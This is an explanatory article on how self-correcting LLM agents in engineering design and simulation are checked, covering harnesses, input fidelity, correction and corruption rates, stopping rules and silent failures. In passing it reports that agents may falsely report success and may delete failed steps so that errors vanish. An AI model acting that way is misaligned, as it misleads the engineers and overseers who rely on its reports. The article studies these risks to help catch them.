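# Trustworthiness and transparency of self-correcting LLM agents in engineering work

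## How an engineering agent works and what counts as a correct result

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, including code and commands. An LLM agent is such a model connected to tools. The model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose its next action. Most of the tools in engineering work are ones engineers already use, such as meshing programs, solvers and tables of steel sections. A self-correcting agent also revises its own output before it hands over a result. Whoever receives that result needs to know whether it is right and whether the record of the run shows how the agent reached it.

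In 2026 such agents work on chip design, simulation and structural design. In chip design, Synopsys offers agents for verification, analog layout and power analysis, according to EE World's *AI agents automate silicon-to-systems engineering workflows*. Siemens and Nvidia are developing long-running agents that test their decisions against physics-based design tools, according to Evertiq's *Siemens, Nvidia advance self-verifying agentic AI workflows* (2026). In simulation, Synopsys (2026) released an agent in its Ansys software that helps engineers repair meshing failures, though only for exploratory use. LeMagIT's *Chez ANSYS, les agents IA automatisent aussi les processus de simulation* reports that engineers still have to validate the set-up steps and that customers have not yet deployed the agents widely. In structural design, *Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes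 a research system in which a language model proposes changes to a building's sections, cores and walls, and a physics engine tests each version against seismic and wind codes. The commercial accounts rely largely on vendors' claims about their own products and don't report how often the agents are right.

### The model, the harness and the loop

The model by itself only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, runs the tools and applies rules. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines the agent by the model's role as its central decision-making component. The harness sets the conditions for those decisions. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) lists what a harness controls, including what the model sees, which tools it may call, when validation happens and when execution may stop.

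*What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) proposes a test for harnesses that a buyer or builder can apply. A harness must have a loop, tools, some management of the text that the model sees at each step, and at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys its instructions. The last condition matters because a model that meets an obstacle may falsely report success, and telling it not to is a weak safeguard. In a structural calculation, such a control could be a few lines of code that read the deflection from the solver's output file and compare it with the limit, instead of accepting the model's statement that the beam passes.

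A small beam shows the loop at work. It is steel, spans 6 m and is simply supported, meaning that its supports hold up the ends but leave them free to rotate. It carries a permanent load of 3 kN/m from the floor and its own weight, and an imposed load of 7 kN/m from people and furniture, 10 kN/m in all. The deflection limit is the span divided by 250, or 24 mm. The deflection at midspan is

δ = 5wL⁴ / (384EI)

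where w is the load per metre, L the span, E the stiffness of the steel (210 GPa) and I the second moment of area, which measures how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending. The agent has to find the lightest adequate section in the IPE range, a European series of I-shaped sections.

1. Propose: the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names an IPE 220 (I = 2,772 cm⁴), the span and the load of 10 kN/m.
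2. Run: the harness turns that text into numbers and starts the calculation.
3. Read: the harness adds the result, 29.0 mm, to the text that the model sees next, along with the news that it exceeds 24 mm.
4. Revise: the model proposes an IPE 240 (I = 3,892 cm⁴). The deflection falls to 20.6 mm, the check passes and the harness ends the run.

Only the deflection check appears here. A real design also has to satisfy limits on bending strength, shear and sideways buckling, among others.

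Errors can occur even in this short loop. *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling* (Wilke, 2026) places many agent errors at the point where software converts the model's text into engineering data, including malformed output, mismatched units and invented values. Some are obvious. If the harness reads 2,772 cm⁴ as 2,772 mm⁴, the beam's calculated deflection is 290 metres.

Larger systems split the loop among several agents. In *A Self-Correcting Multi-Agent Framework for Language-Based Physics Simulation and Explanation*, Park, Moon and Ryu describe a cycle of planning, acting, reflecting and revising for finite element simulation. The finite element method divides a body into a mesh of small pieces and solves the equations of physics approximately over them. One agent fills in details that the user left out, another writes the solver code and a third runs it. If the code has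 a syntax error, the solver diverges or the output is physically inconsistent, a diagnosis agent steps in and may suggest a finer mesh or a shorter time step. A run that shows none of these problems goes straight to the report.

### Where the information for a correction comes from

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" for revision that uses no information from outside the model. For the beam, this would mean asking the model to review its answer without giving it any new information. External feedback is information from a solver, test, code checker, document or person that the model uses to revise its answer, such as the 29.0 mm in the beam example.

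Huang and colleagues distinguished intrinsic self-correction from correction that uses external feedback because some earlier reports of success had used the known right answers to decide when the model should stop revising, and those answers aren't available outside a benchmark. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) keeps the distinction because an improvement that depends on external feedback does not show that the model can find its own mistakes.

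In engineering this distinction is hard to make, because the solver is separate from the model but runs on input the model wrote. The figure of 29.0 mm gives the model new information about the effect of a 10 kN/m load, but not about whether the brief specifies that load. To check the load, the agent has to go back to the drawings, the load schedule or the client.

### Why early choices bind later ones

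Engineers make decisions in order, taking the earlier ones as given at each step. They fix the geometry, then the material, supports and loads, then the mesh and solver settings, and only then compare a result with the design code, the rules the structure must satisfy.

Wilke's system follows such a chain, starting from a photograph of a steel bracket. Its agents estimate the geometry and material, choose the supports and loads, build a mesh, run the solver and check the result against a design code. Each agent can read everything earlier agents wrote, which helps it question their assumptions but also lets a misjudged thickness affect the mesh, the stresses and the code check. Wilke therefore puts gates between the stages. A gate can pass the work, pass it with a warning or reject it. Rejected work goes back with instructions to the agent responsible, or to an earlier one if the fault began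 there. In the demonstration, a gate allows at most five rounds before a person takes over, and a professional engineer still has to sign the final report.

Later steps cannot correct a wrong early choice about the beam's supports. Suppose the agent wrongly models the ends as clamped, so that they cannot rotate. The deflection formula becomes wL⁴ / (384EI), a fifth of the earlier value, and the IPE 220 deflects 5.8 mm. Refining the mesh will only bring the answer closer to 5.8 mm, and if the agent looks for a lighter section, it will find one. To restore the missing rotation, the agent has to go back to the choice of support and rerun every step after it.

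Telling the agent to make the safe assumption at the start does not solve this. Wilke points out that an assumption that is safe for one check can be unsafe for another. Assuming clamped ends is optimistic for deflection but pessimistic for the connections, since each connection must then resist a 30 kNm bending moment that a simple support would not transmit.

### Four questions about a finished run

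"Is the result correct?" covers four separate questions, and a yes to one does not settle the next.

The easiest check is whether the program ran, because the operating system reports it, but a completed run is also the weakest evidence that the result is correct. A finite element program can run and give plausible output while computing the wrong thing, as Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) note in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*.

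Verification means checking whether the equations were solved correctly. NAFEMS, an international association for engineering simulation, divides it into two parts in *Verification and Validation*. Code verification tests whether the software implements its equations properly, and vendors do much of that work. Solution verification estimates the numerical error in one simulation, for instance by refining the mesh until the answer stops changing. NAFEMS leaves final responsibility for both with the analyst or organisation that uses the model. For the beam, verification means checking the arithmetic.

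Input fidelity is how closely the agent's model matches the problem it was asked to solve, including the loads, supports, materials, geometry and governing equations. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows five simulations of diffusion around a cavity that converge without warnings and produce fields that look reasonable. Each departs from its specification in one respect: a boundary condition, a source term, the diffusivity, the treatment of time or the initial state.

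Jiang and colleagues check whether a design meets the code by calculating a signed margin for every requirement. For an upper limit, the margin is the limit minus the computed value, divided by the limit. The design passes only if its lowest margin is zero or more. For deflection, the margin is 0.14 for the IPE 240 and −0.21 for the IPE 220, so the IPE 220 fails.

Established simulation terminology has no agreed place for input fidelity. NAFEMS distinguishes verification from validation, which addresses the question "did we solve the right equations?" by comparing the simulation with physical measurements. A calculation with the wrong load can pass both, because its arithmetic is sound and a laboratory beam under the same wrong load would deflect as predicted. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines verification more broadly, as the extent to which a model complies with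 its requirements and specifications, so under that definition a wrong load is a verification failure. Song and colleagues place their own check before both activities because, they argue, traditional verification and validation assume an input file that already encodes the right equations. A separate name for input fidelity is useful for agents because the language model now turns the written brief into an input file, and a reviewer who asks only for "verification" may receive a mesh study.

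Validation is still necessary because real supports are never perfectly free to rotate. Engineers can learn how much this matters only from measurement or experience, and the agent's loop provides neither.

### The beam with a missing load

Now suppose the agent mistakenly omits the permanent load of 3 kN/m and uses only the imposed load of 7 kN/m from the brief. Everything else stays the same.

| Section | Load in the model | Deflection | Margin on 24 mm | Check | Adequate under 10 kN/m? |
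|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPE 220 | 10 kN/m | 29.0 mm | −0.21 | fails | no |
| IPE 240 | 10 kN/m | 20.6 mm | 0.14 | passes | yes |
| IPE 220 | 7 kN/m | 20.3 mm | 0.15 | passes | no |

The IPE 220 passes at the first attempt, and the loop stops on a wrong design. The program ran, and both the 20.3 mm deflection for 7 kN/m and its comparison with the 24 mm limit are correct. Only input fidelity failed, which meant the code check applied to a different floor. The wrong design has a slightly better margin than the right one, so a reviewer who ranks results by margin would worry about it less. The load does not look odd either, because engineers often calculate deflection under imposed load alone, against a separate limit.

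A check is any procedure that accepts or rejects the agent's work. A false acceptance occurs when a check passes work that is wrong, as the deflection check does here. A silent failure is a run that ends normally with plausible but wrong results. The two often occur together, but a run with no checks can fail silently, and a later check can catch an error that an earlier one accepted.

Rearranging the formula shows that the beam needs a second moment of area of at least 3,348 cm⁴ under 10 kN/m, but only 2,344 cm⁴ under 7 kN/m. The IPE 220 falls between the two, so the omission changes whether it passes. If the agent had left out only 1 kN/m, the IPE 220 would still have failed and the agent would have gone on to the IPE 240, reaching the right section from a wrong model. A correct final choice is therefore weak evidence that the inputs were correct.

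Comparing the 7 kN/m load with the brief exposes the error immediately, if the load and its source are recorded where a reader can find them. Recording them is one purpose of a decision log. Repeating the calculation does not expose the error, because a second solver given the same input also returns 20.3 mm, as does the model if it only redoes its arithmetic.

The stopping rule makes matters worse, because a loop that runs until the check passes tends to stop on errors that make a design look better than it is. Suppose the agent had counted the permanent load twice and used 13 kN/m. The IPE 240 would then deflect 26.8 mm and fail the check, so the loop would continue. The model could correct the load in a later iteration, and at worst the client would pay for a heavier beam. If an error instead makes the design pass, the run ends and the model has no further chance to correct it.

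Other fields have the same problem. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) distinguishes loud errors from silent ones. Running a simulation at 3,000 K when the user asked for 300 K is a loud error because the results are obviously unphysical. Misusing an analysis option can be a silent error because the simulation finishes, the data look plausible, and only inspecting the script reveals the fault. *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors* (2026) tests a simple circuit of two equal resistors across a 5 V supply, which should produce 2.50 V at the midpoint. When the lower resistor is connected to an unused node instead of to ground, the circuit simulator ngspice solves the circuit as written, reports no error, and returns 5.00 V. That test did not involve a language model.

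## Estimating whether another round of self-correction will help

Another round of revision can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Whether an agent should revise again depends on how often each happens and on how many answers are already right. An engineer can measure these three quantities on a set of tasks with known answers, then use a short calculation to estimate whether another round will help.

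### The two-rate model

Suppose an agent attempts many tasks, gets a fraction a of them right, and then revises every answer once. The correction rate c is the chance that the revision turns a wrong answer right. The corruption rate g is the chance that it turns a right answer wrong. The right answers afterwards are the right ones that survived plus the wrong ones that the revision repaired:

next accuracy = a(1 − g) + (1 − a)c

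Subtracting a leaves the change in accuracy, (1 − a)c − ag. The round helps only if (1 − a)c exceeds ag.

If an agent attempts 1,000 tasks with a = 0.80 and c = 0.20, it starts with 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, and revision corrects 40 of the wrong ones. If g = 0.10, revision also makes 80 right answers wrong, and accuracy falls to 0.76. If g = 0.02, it makes only 16 right answers wrong, and accuracy rises to 0.824. At g = 0.05, accuracy stays at 0.80 because revision makes 40 right answers wrong, as many as it corrects.

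If the agent keeps revising, its accuracy a settles at c/(c + g), where the repairs in each round, (1 − a)c, equal the losses, ag. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that value by 1 − c − g.

| Corruption rate | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.800 | 0.760 | 0.732 | 0.712 | 0.689 | 0.667 |
| 0.02 | 0.800 | 0.824 | 0.843 | 0.857 | 0.878 | 0.909 |

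The limit, c/(c + g), does not depend on the starting accuracy, and another round helps only while accuracy is below it. With g = 0.10, the revision step that lowers the accuracy of an agent at 0.80 would raise an agent at 0.50 to 0.55.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same recursion and limit. *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng) states the break-even rule as a ratio, with another revision worthwhile only when the correction rate c divided by the corruption rate g exceeds a/(1 − a), where a is the current accuracy. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) points out that this threshold rises steeply with accuracy. At 75% accuracy the correction rate must be more than 3 times the corruption rate, and at 95% more than 19 times. An agent that is right 95% of the time therefore loses accuracy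 if g exceeds about 5%, even if the revision repairs every error.

### What the model assumes

The calculation for a single round is exact. Predicting later rounds requires assuming that c and g stay constant and that the outcome of a revision depends only on whether the current answer is right.

Yang and colleagues tested the prediction on eight language models and eight datasets. They measured the rates in one round, predicted the accuracy over five, and found that the predicted curves closely fitted the measured accuracy. But the models, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, are now old, and several have fewer than 10 billion parameters. They also gave the model only its latest answer in each round, which removes most of the memory of earlier rounds, while an engineering agent usually has its earlier attempts and solver results in its context.

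The assumption of constant rates is most likely to fail when some errors are harder to fix than others. Suppose 200 answers are wrong, and the agent can never fix 100 of them but in each round fixes 40% of the rest that are still wrong. The first round fixes 40 of 200, so c appears to be 0.20. The second fixes 24 of the remaining 160, or 0.15. The rate keeps falling because the 100 unfixable errors make up a growing share of those left.

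Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, observed something similar on harder school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-Chat got 30 of 500 problems wrong. One round of reflection fixed 20% of these errors, and two more rounds added almost nothing. If each round had fixed 20% of the remaining errors, three rounds would have fixed 49%. By the model's own classification, 44% of its errors came from setting up or interpreting the problem, the same kind of error as leaving a load off the beam. The sample is small, and nobody checked the classification by hand. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found a confidence signal inside the model that predicts which errors it can correct, which points to one source of the variation.

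The mix of tasks also affects how well measured rates predict accuracy. In Reitich's experiments, a small model solved arithmetic problems again while shown another model's worked solution. Rates measured on one sample predicted accuracy on a fresh sample with the same mix with an average error of 0.8 percentage points. When the new sample contained problems of only one difficulty level, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced the error to 3.8 points. Rates from a pilot on simple beams may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on continuous frames.

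### Measuring both rates on a pilot set

A pilot needs tasks like those the agent will face, with answers that someone has established independently.

1. Run the agent and save its answer before the revision.
2. Let it revise once, under the conditions of real use, and save the new answer.
3. Mark both answers by the same rule.
4. Divide the repaired answers by the number wrong at the start to get c, and the spoiled answers by the number right at the start to get g.

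Comparing overall accuracy before and after a round of self-correction is not enough, because it gives only the difference between repairs and losses. The marking rule also has to test what the engineer cares about. It should compare the loads, supports and chosen section with the known solution, because a design can pass the deflection check with a load missing, as the beam example showed.

A small pilot gives only weak evidence of whether another round will help. Suppose an agent gets 160 of 200 tasks right and 40 wrong, and revision repairs 8 of the wrong answers and spoils 3 of the right ones. The estimated repair rate is c = 0.20 and the estimated spoiling rate is g = 0.019. These estimates favour revision, but their 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 0.09 to 0.36 for c and 0.004 to 0.054 for g. If repairs and losses were equally common, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3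 would still occur by chance about 23% of the time. With 500 tasks and the same rates, the split would be about 20 to 8, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

As agents improve, they make fewer errors, which makes c harder to estimate. DeepSeek made 30 errors in Li's study and corrected 5 of them when asked once to check its work, a rate of 17% with an interval from 6% to 35%. A count of zero spoiled answers needs care because g = 0 implies that endless revision would reach 100% accuracy. Reitich adds 0.5 to each count of changed answers and 1 to its total, so 0 spoiled answers out of 160 gives an estimate of 0.003.

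The rates depend on the whole set-up, including the instructions and the information the model sees. Llama 3.2's accuracy on 500 arithmetic problems fell from 83.8% to 67.4% when Reitich gave it Mistral's worked solutions. With the roles reversed, Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. In a separate test, Llama 3.2 revised 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when it saw only the task and the program, and 100 when it also saw material written by Mistral. These are small open models, so the numbers won't carry over to current agents, but it still makes sense to measure the rates again after changing the model, the prompt or the supporting documents.

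### When to stop

If the pilot accuracy is at or above c/(c + g), revising every answer will make the results worse on average, so the best number of revisions is zero.

Below that point, another round is worthwhile only if the expected gain justifies the cost. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) treats this as a sequence of choices. After each round, the harness compares the value of the current result with the expected value of continuing minus the cost of another round, and stops if the current result is worth at least as much. In the paper's data, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT Codex Mini 5.1 each revised programs for 50 coding tasks ten times. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while cost grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

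Their harness also keeps the best-scoring program so far, which prevents a bad revision from replacing a better result. This protection depends on how well the score reflects the quality of the result. If the score were deflection margin, the under-loaded IPE 220 would beat the correct IPE 240.

A harness can also decide answer by answer. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, estimate the probability that the current answer is right from the votes of an imperfect checker. They revise only while that probability is below c/(c + g). This can make a harmful round useful. Return to the 1,000 tasks with a = 0.80, c = 0.20 and g = 0.10, and add a checker that rejects 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones:

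- It rejects 140 wrong answers and 80 right ones. A rejected answer has a 36% chance of being right, well below the break-even value of 67%, so the agent revises it.
- An accepted answer has a 92% chance of being right, so the agent leaves it alone.
- Revising the 220 rejected answers repairs 28 and spoils 8. Accuracy rises to 0.82, whereas revising everything would have lowered it to 0.76.

The example assumes that c and g are the same for rejected answers as for all answers, which a pilot should test. Wu, Shen and colleagues estimate the two rates from at most 300 before-and-after pairs with known outcomes. On a deliberately difficult test based on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, their rule scored 60.6 percentage points higher than a fixed five rounds of repair and used 0.72 rounds on average. Part of that gap reflects the damage done by compulsory repair, as the corruption rate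 came close to 0.94 in some of their runs. The method also treats repeated votes on an answer as independent, which is doubtful when they all come from one model that misreads the brief the same way each time.

Without measured rates, a harness can use simpler stopping rules. *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) stops when an estimated error score barely changes, when answers alternate, or after three rounds, and restores the previous version if the score gets worse. Accuracy fell from 79.8% to 76.7% without the component that decides when to stop, and allowing a fourth round did not improve accuracy. The tests used GPT-4 on problems that mostly contained planted errors, so the figures are a weak guide to current agents. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) suggests stopping once the text stops changing. That saves money, but an incorrect report, such as one on the under-loaded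 beam, could stay the same through every round.

### When intrinsic self-correction works

Early evidence was discouraging. In 2023, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its answers to 200 GSM8K problems, and the number of correct answers fell from 191 to 183. Reitich's reanalysis shows how little can be learned from such totals about which answers changed. Only nine answers were wrong initially, so the review must have made between 8 and 17 correct answers wrong, but it may have corrected anywhere from none to all nine of the wrong ones. When Huang and colleagues used the known solutions to protect correct answers from revision, the total rose to 195.

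*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey by Kamoi and colleagues, found no earlier work in which prompting a model to criticise itself succeeded on general tasks. Self-correction did work with reliable external feedback, after large-scale training, or on tasks unusually well suited to it, such as those with answers that can be checked in separate parts. The models in both papers are now long out of date.

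Later studies find gains as well as losses. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on about 100 questions from each of several datasets. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, raised average accuracy on the difficult science test GPQA from 18.6% to 40.7%. Reflexion lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 18.8 points without external tools and raised it by 3.4 points with them. Models already trained to reason at length gained little. All the models tested, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning models, are also old.

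Stav and colleagues tested newer models in 2026 and reported how many answers changed in each direction, which is enough to calculate both rates. Their tasks included Boolean satisfiability (finding true-or-false values that meet a list of logical conditions), BBEH (a set of hard reasoning problems), and Humanity's Last Exam (a test of expert knowledge).

| Model and task | Accuracy before | c | g | Accuracy after | Break-even accuracy |
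|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, satisfiability | 34.6% | 0.50 | 0.06 | 65.0% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH open-ended | 80.9% | 0.09 | 0.005 | 82.3% | 95% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 0.25 | 0.03 | 85.1% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 0.20 | 0.38 | 34.5% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 0.12 | 0.77 | 13.5% | 14% |

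Only the first two changes are statistically significant. A rise in accuracy does not prove that a model revises well. In the last row, Haiku changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose slightly because it had so few right answers to begin with. On multiple-choice questions, some of the revised answers may be little more than new guesses.

Satisfiability problems suit self-correction because their solutions are hard to find but easy to check. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of all these problems. Among the BBEH sub-tasks, gains were also larger where answers were easier to verify (correlation 0.65), although language models supplied the verifiability scores. An engineering agent can likewise check a deflection against a stated limit without outside help, but it cannot check a load against a brief that is missing from its context.

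Poor judgement of right answers raises the corruption rate. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models could not reliably recognise their right answers and broke more answers than they fixed over several rounds. In *S²R* (2025), a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, recognised 87% of right answers and 67% of wrong ones when it checked mathematics answers by solving the problems again. When it checked them without solving the problems again, it recognised 77% of right answers and 78% of wrong ones. The second method catches more errors but exposes more right answers to revision.

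The way a harness labels earlier work also affects whether a model points out errors in it. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, planted a false statement in a model's reasoning, then presented the same words as coming from a user, a tool or a stored memory. With these outside labels, the rate at which models explicitly rejected the statement rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. The increase was significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, though each combination had only 30 cases. Final accuracy did not improve, because the models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error. Relabelling is therefore more useful for exposing errors to a reader than for fixing them.

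Researchers disagree about the value of later rounds. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) finds that a model revising its own output gains little after the first pass, and recommends independent attempts or external checks instead. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), further rounds continued to correct wrong answers, with limited losses of correct ones. That study tracked the majority answer among several parallel attempts, which may explain part of the difference, since one spoiled attempt need not change the majority. For Gemma 3 4B, a small model, *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that most successful corrections took three to five steps. It also found that revision helps only when a model is capable enough to make more useful corrections than harmful ones.

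Training can change both rates. In SCoRe, a 2024 method described in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), the model answers a question, is told that its solution may contain an error, and answers again. The basic reward for each attempt is 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) starts with models that are good at answering but poor at revising. During training, it tells the models whether their first attempts succeeded, then teaches them to rephrase right answers and to criticise and redo wrong ones.

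Some of the improvement after such training comes from better first attempts. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) found this in models trained to write code that reproduces a chart. A buyer comparing two models should therefore ask for each model's accuracy before revision along with both rates.

### What happens when the feedback is correct and complete

When a self-correction loop fails, either the feedback was poor or the model could not act on it. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes by making the feedback perfect. It tested 19 models on three kinds of writing task, with 480 cases of each. The models had to hit an exact word count while keeping certain phrases, put given words in set places, or write a required number of sentences while avoiding forbidden words or staying within limits on sentence length. After every draft, a program listed all the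 remaining violations. The model could revise up to eight times, and the loop stopped at the first draft that met every requirement.

| Model | Exact length | Word placement | Combined rules | Mean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
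| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

When Llama 3.1 8B and three other small models revised identical drafts to an exact length, Llama succeeded 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points more often than the others. The drafts were the same, so weaker first drafts do not explain these gaps. Model size does not explain them either, since Llama beat a Qwen model four times as large.

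The experiment is also a severe test of the constant-rate assumption. Because the loop stops at the first success, it cannot turn a right answer into a wrong one, so g is zero and the two-rate model predicts that accuracy will rise towards 100%. Even at a correction rate of 0.20, 83% of initially wrong drafts would be correct after eight revisions. Many LLMs levelled off far below 83%. Depending on the task, between 79% and 90% of their failed runs repeated an earlier draft word for word. Runs that had repeated a draft by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed later.

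When Llama was stuck repeating a draft on an exact-length task, clearing the earlier conversation made its next revision 42 percentage points more likely to break the repetition, but raised final success by only 11 points, to 21.7%. A harness can still use repetition as a warning. It can compare each new draft with the earlier ones and, at the first exact repeat, hand the task to a person or another method instead of running the remaining rounds.

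The results suggest that correct and complete feedback is not enough for many models, so a builder who adds a better checker to a weak model may see little benefit. The strongest models, however, nearly close the gap when the constraints are simple and a program can check all of them. A builder can expect similar help with engineering requirements of that kind, such as a deflection limit or a permitted list of sections. A solver's feedback is rarely so complete, because the solver does not check input fidelity.

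## Errors that produce no error message

An agent that revises its work only after a crash cannot repair errors that don't cause one, and it stops at the first output that runs without crashing. An input that describes the wrong problem but runs cleanly produces no error message, so nothing prompts the agent to change it.

Suppose the script for the 6 m beam misspells the name of the file that holds the steel sections and also leaves out the permanent load. The first run crashes because the file doesn't exist. The model corrects the name, the second run finishes, and the deflection of 20.3 mm passes the check. The correction was sound, but it allowed the script to give the engineer a wrong design, because the permanent load is still missing.

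A repair can also introduce a new error. Deleting or simplifying the failed step is often the quickest way to make an error message disappear, and the shortened script may then run to the end.

### How retries multiply false acceptances

Suppose an agent gets 30% of its attempts right, each attempt is independent, and the check passes every right answer and 20% of the wrong ones. In 1,000 runs with one attempt each, 300 answers are right and 700 are wrong, and the check passes 140 of the wrong ones. So 14% of runs end with wrong work being accepted, and 56% end in a visible failure. Now suppose the harness retries after each rejection, up to a limit.

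| Attempts allowed | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Nothing accepted | Wrong share of accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 14.0% | 56.0% | 32% |
| 2 | 46.8% | 21.8% | 31.4% | 32% |
| 3 | 56.2% | 26.2% | 17.6% | 32% |
| 5 | 64.4% | 30.1% | 5.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 68.0% | 31.7% | 0.3% | 32% |

Retries turn visible failures into accepted results, and about a third of those results are wrong. With five attempts, a manager who counts completed runs would see the completion rate rise from 44% to 94%, while the chance of receiving a wrong result more than doubles.

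Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. Let a be the chance that one attempt is both right and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. With up to N attempts, the chance of ending with a right answer is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted work that is right, and it does not depend on N. The second is the chance that at least one attempt passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. With a = 0.30 and s = 0.44, more attempts cannot raise the success rate above 68%, but a stricter check can. If the check passed only 5% of wrong answers, the wrong share of accepted work would fall from 32% to 10%, and five attempts would give a right result in 78% of runs.

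The share of accepted work that is wrong stays at 32% only if every task is equally hard. If half the tasks are easy, with 55% of attempts right, and half are hard, with 5% right, the average is still 30%, and 14% of runs still end with a wrong result accepted after one attempt. But after up to five attempts, 42% of the accepted work is wrong. Of the results that pass only on the fifth attempt, 71% are wrong, because most of the easy tasks have already passed by then. An agent that misreads a brief will probably misread it again on the next attempt, so that task counts as hard here.

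*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of drawing many answers from one model, warned that software tests can pass wrong programs and reject right ones. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan took programs that had passed the ordinary tests of two coding benchmarks and ran them against much larger test sets. Programs from weaker models failed the larger tests more often. For many of those models, even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

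Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a penalty to each accepted program that was wrong. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they tested, even if computing was free. With larger penalties, the best limit could be zero. The models are old and people wrote the tests, so these figures may not apply to an agent that writes its own tests.

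Across 17 models, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed a fixed set of tests rose with the model's accuracy, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The stronger model can still be the safer choice. Suppose every right answer passes. If a model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong answers pass, about 3% of accepted results are wrong. If a model is right 30% of the time and 5% of its wrong answers pass, about 10% are wrong. But a false-acceptance rate measured with one model no longer applies once the builder switches to another.

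### An experiment with and without free code

*Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?* (Zhou, Qian and Leung, April 2026) is one of the few studies to follow runs through a debugging loop and then check the science in the output. The researchers asked six LLMs to analyse river and land data from the Energy Exascale Earth System Model, a large climate simulation. The seven tasks ranged from a three-step summary of river gauges to a 23-step evaluation of the water cycle in six river basins.

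Each model worked from the same task descriptions under two conditions. In the first, it received the file paths, variable names and grid details and wrote a Python script. In the second, it used ESFlow, a framework with a catalogue of 24 analysis tools that experts had validated. The model could only choose tools, set their parameters and connect them, and ordinary software ran the workflow. Every model attempted every task four times per condition, for a total of 168 runs in each.

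Zhou and colleagues sorted the runs into four grades. A success had to match the numerical files of a reference run bit for bit and include all the expected plots. A silent failure had plausible output but different numbers. An obvious failure contained something that any specialist would reject, and a crashed run stopped early or left out a required file. Crashed runs then went into a debugging loop, where the model received its original instructions, the failed script or workflow, and the error message, and had up to three rounds to fix the problem. The other runs did not enter the loop because they had produced no error message.

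| Outcome | Free code, first attempt | Free code, after debugging | Validated tools, first attempt | Validated tools, after debugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 9 | 15 | 137 | 143 |
| Silent failure | 27 | 66 | 8 | 8 |
| Obvious failure | 21 | 37 | 0 | 3 |
| Crash | 111 | 50 | 23 | 14 |

With free code, debugging reduced crashes from 111 to 50. But of the 61 recovered runs, 39 became silent failures, 16 became obvious failures and only 6 became successes. The number of runs with plausible output (successes and silent failures) rose from 36 to 81, and the share of these that were wrong rose from 75% to 81%. With validated tools, about 5% of plausible results were wrong both before and after debugging.

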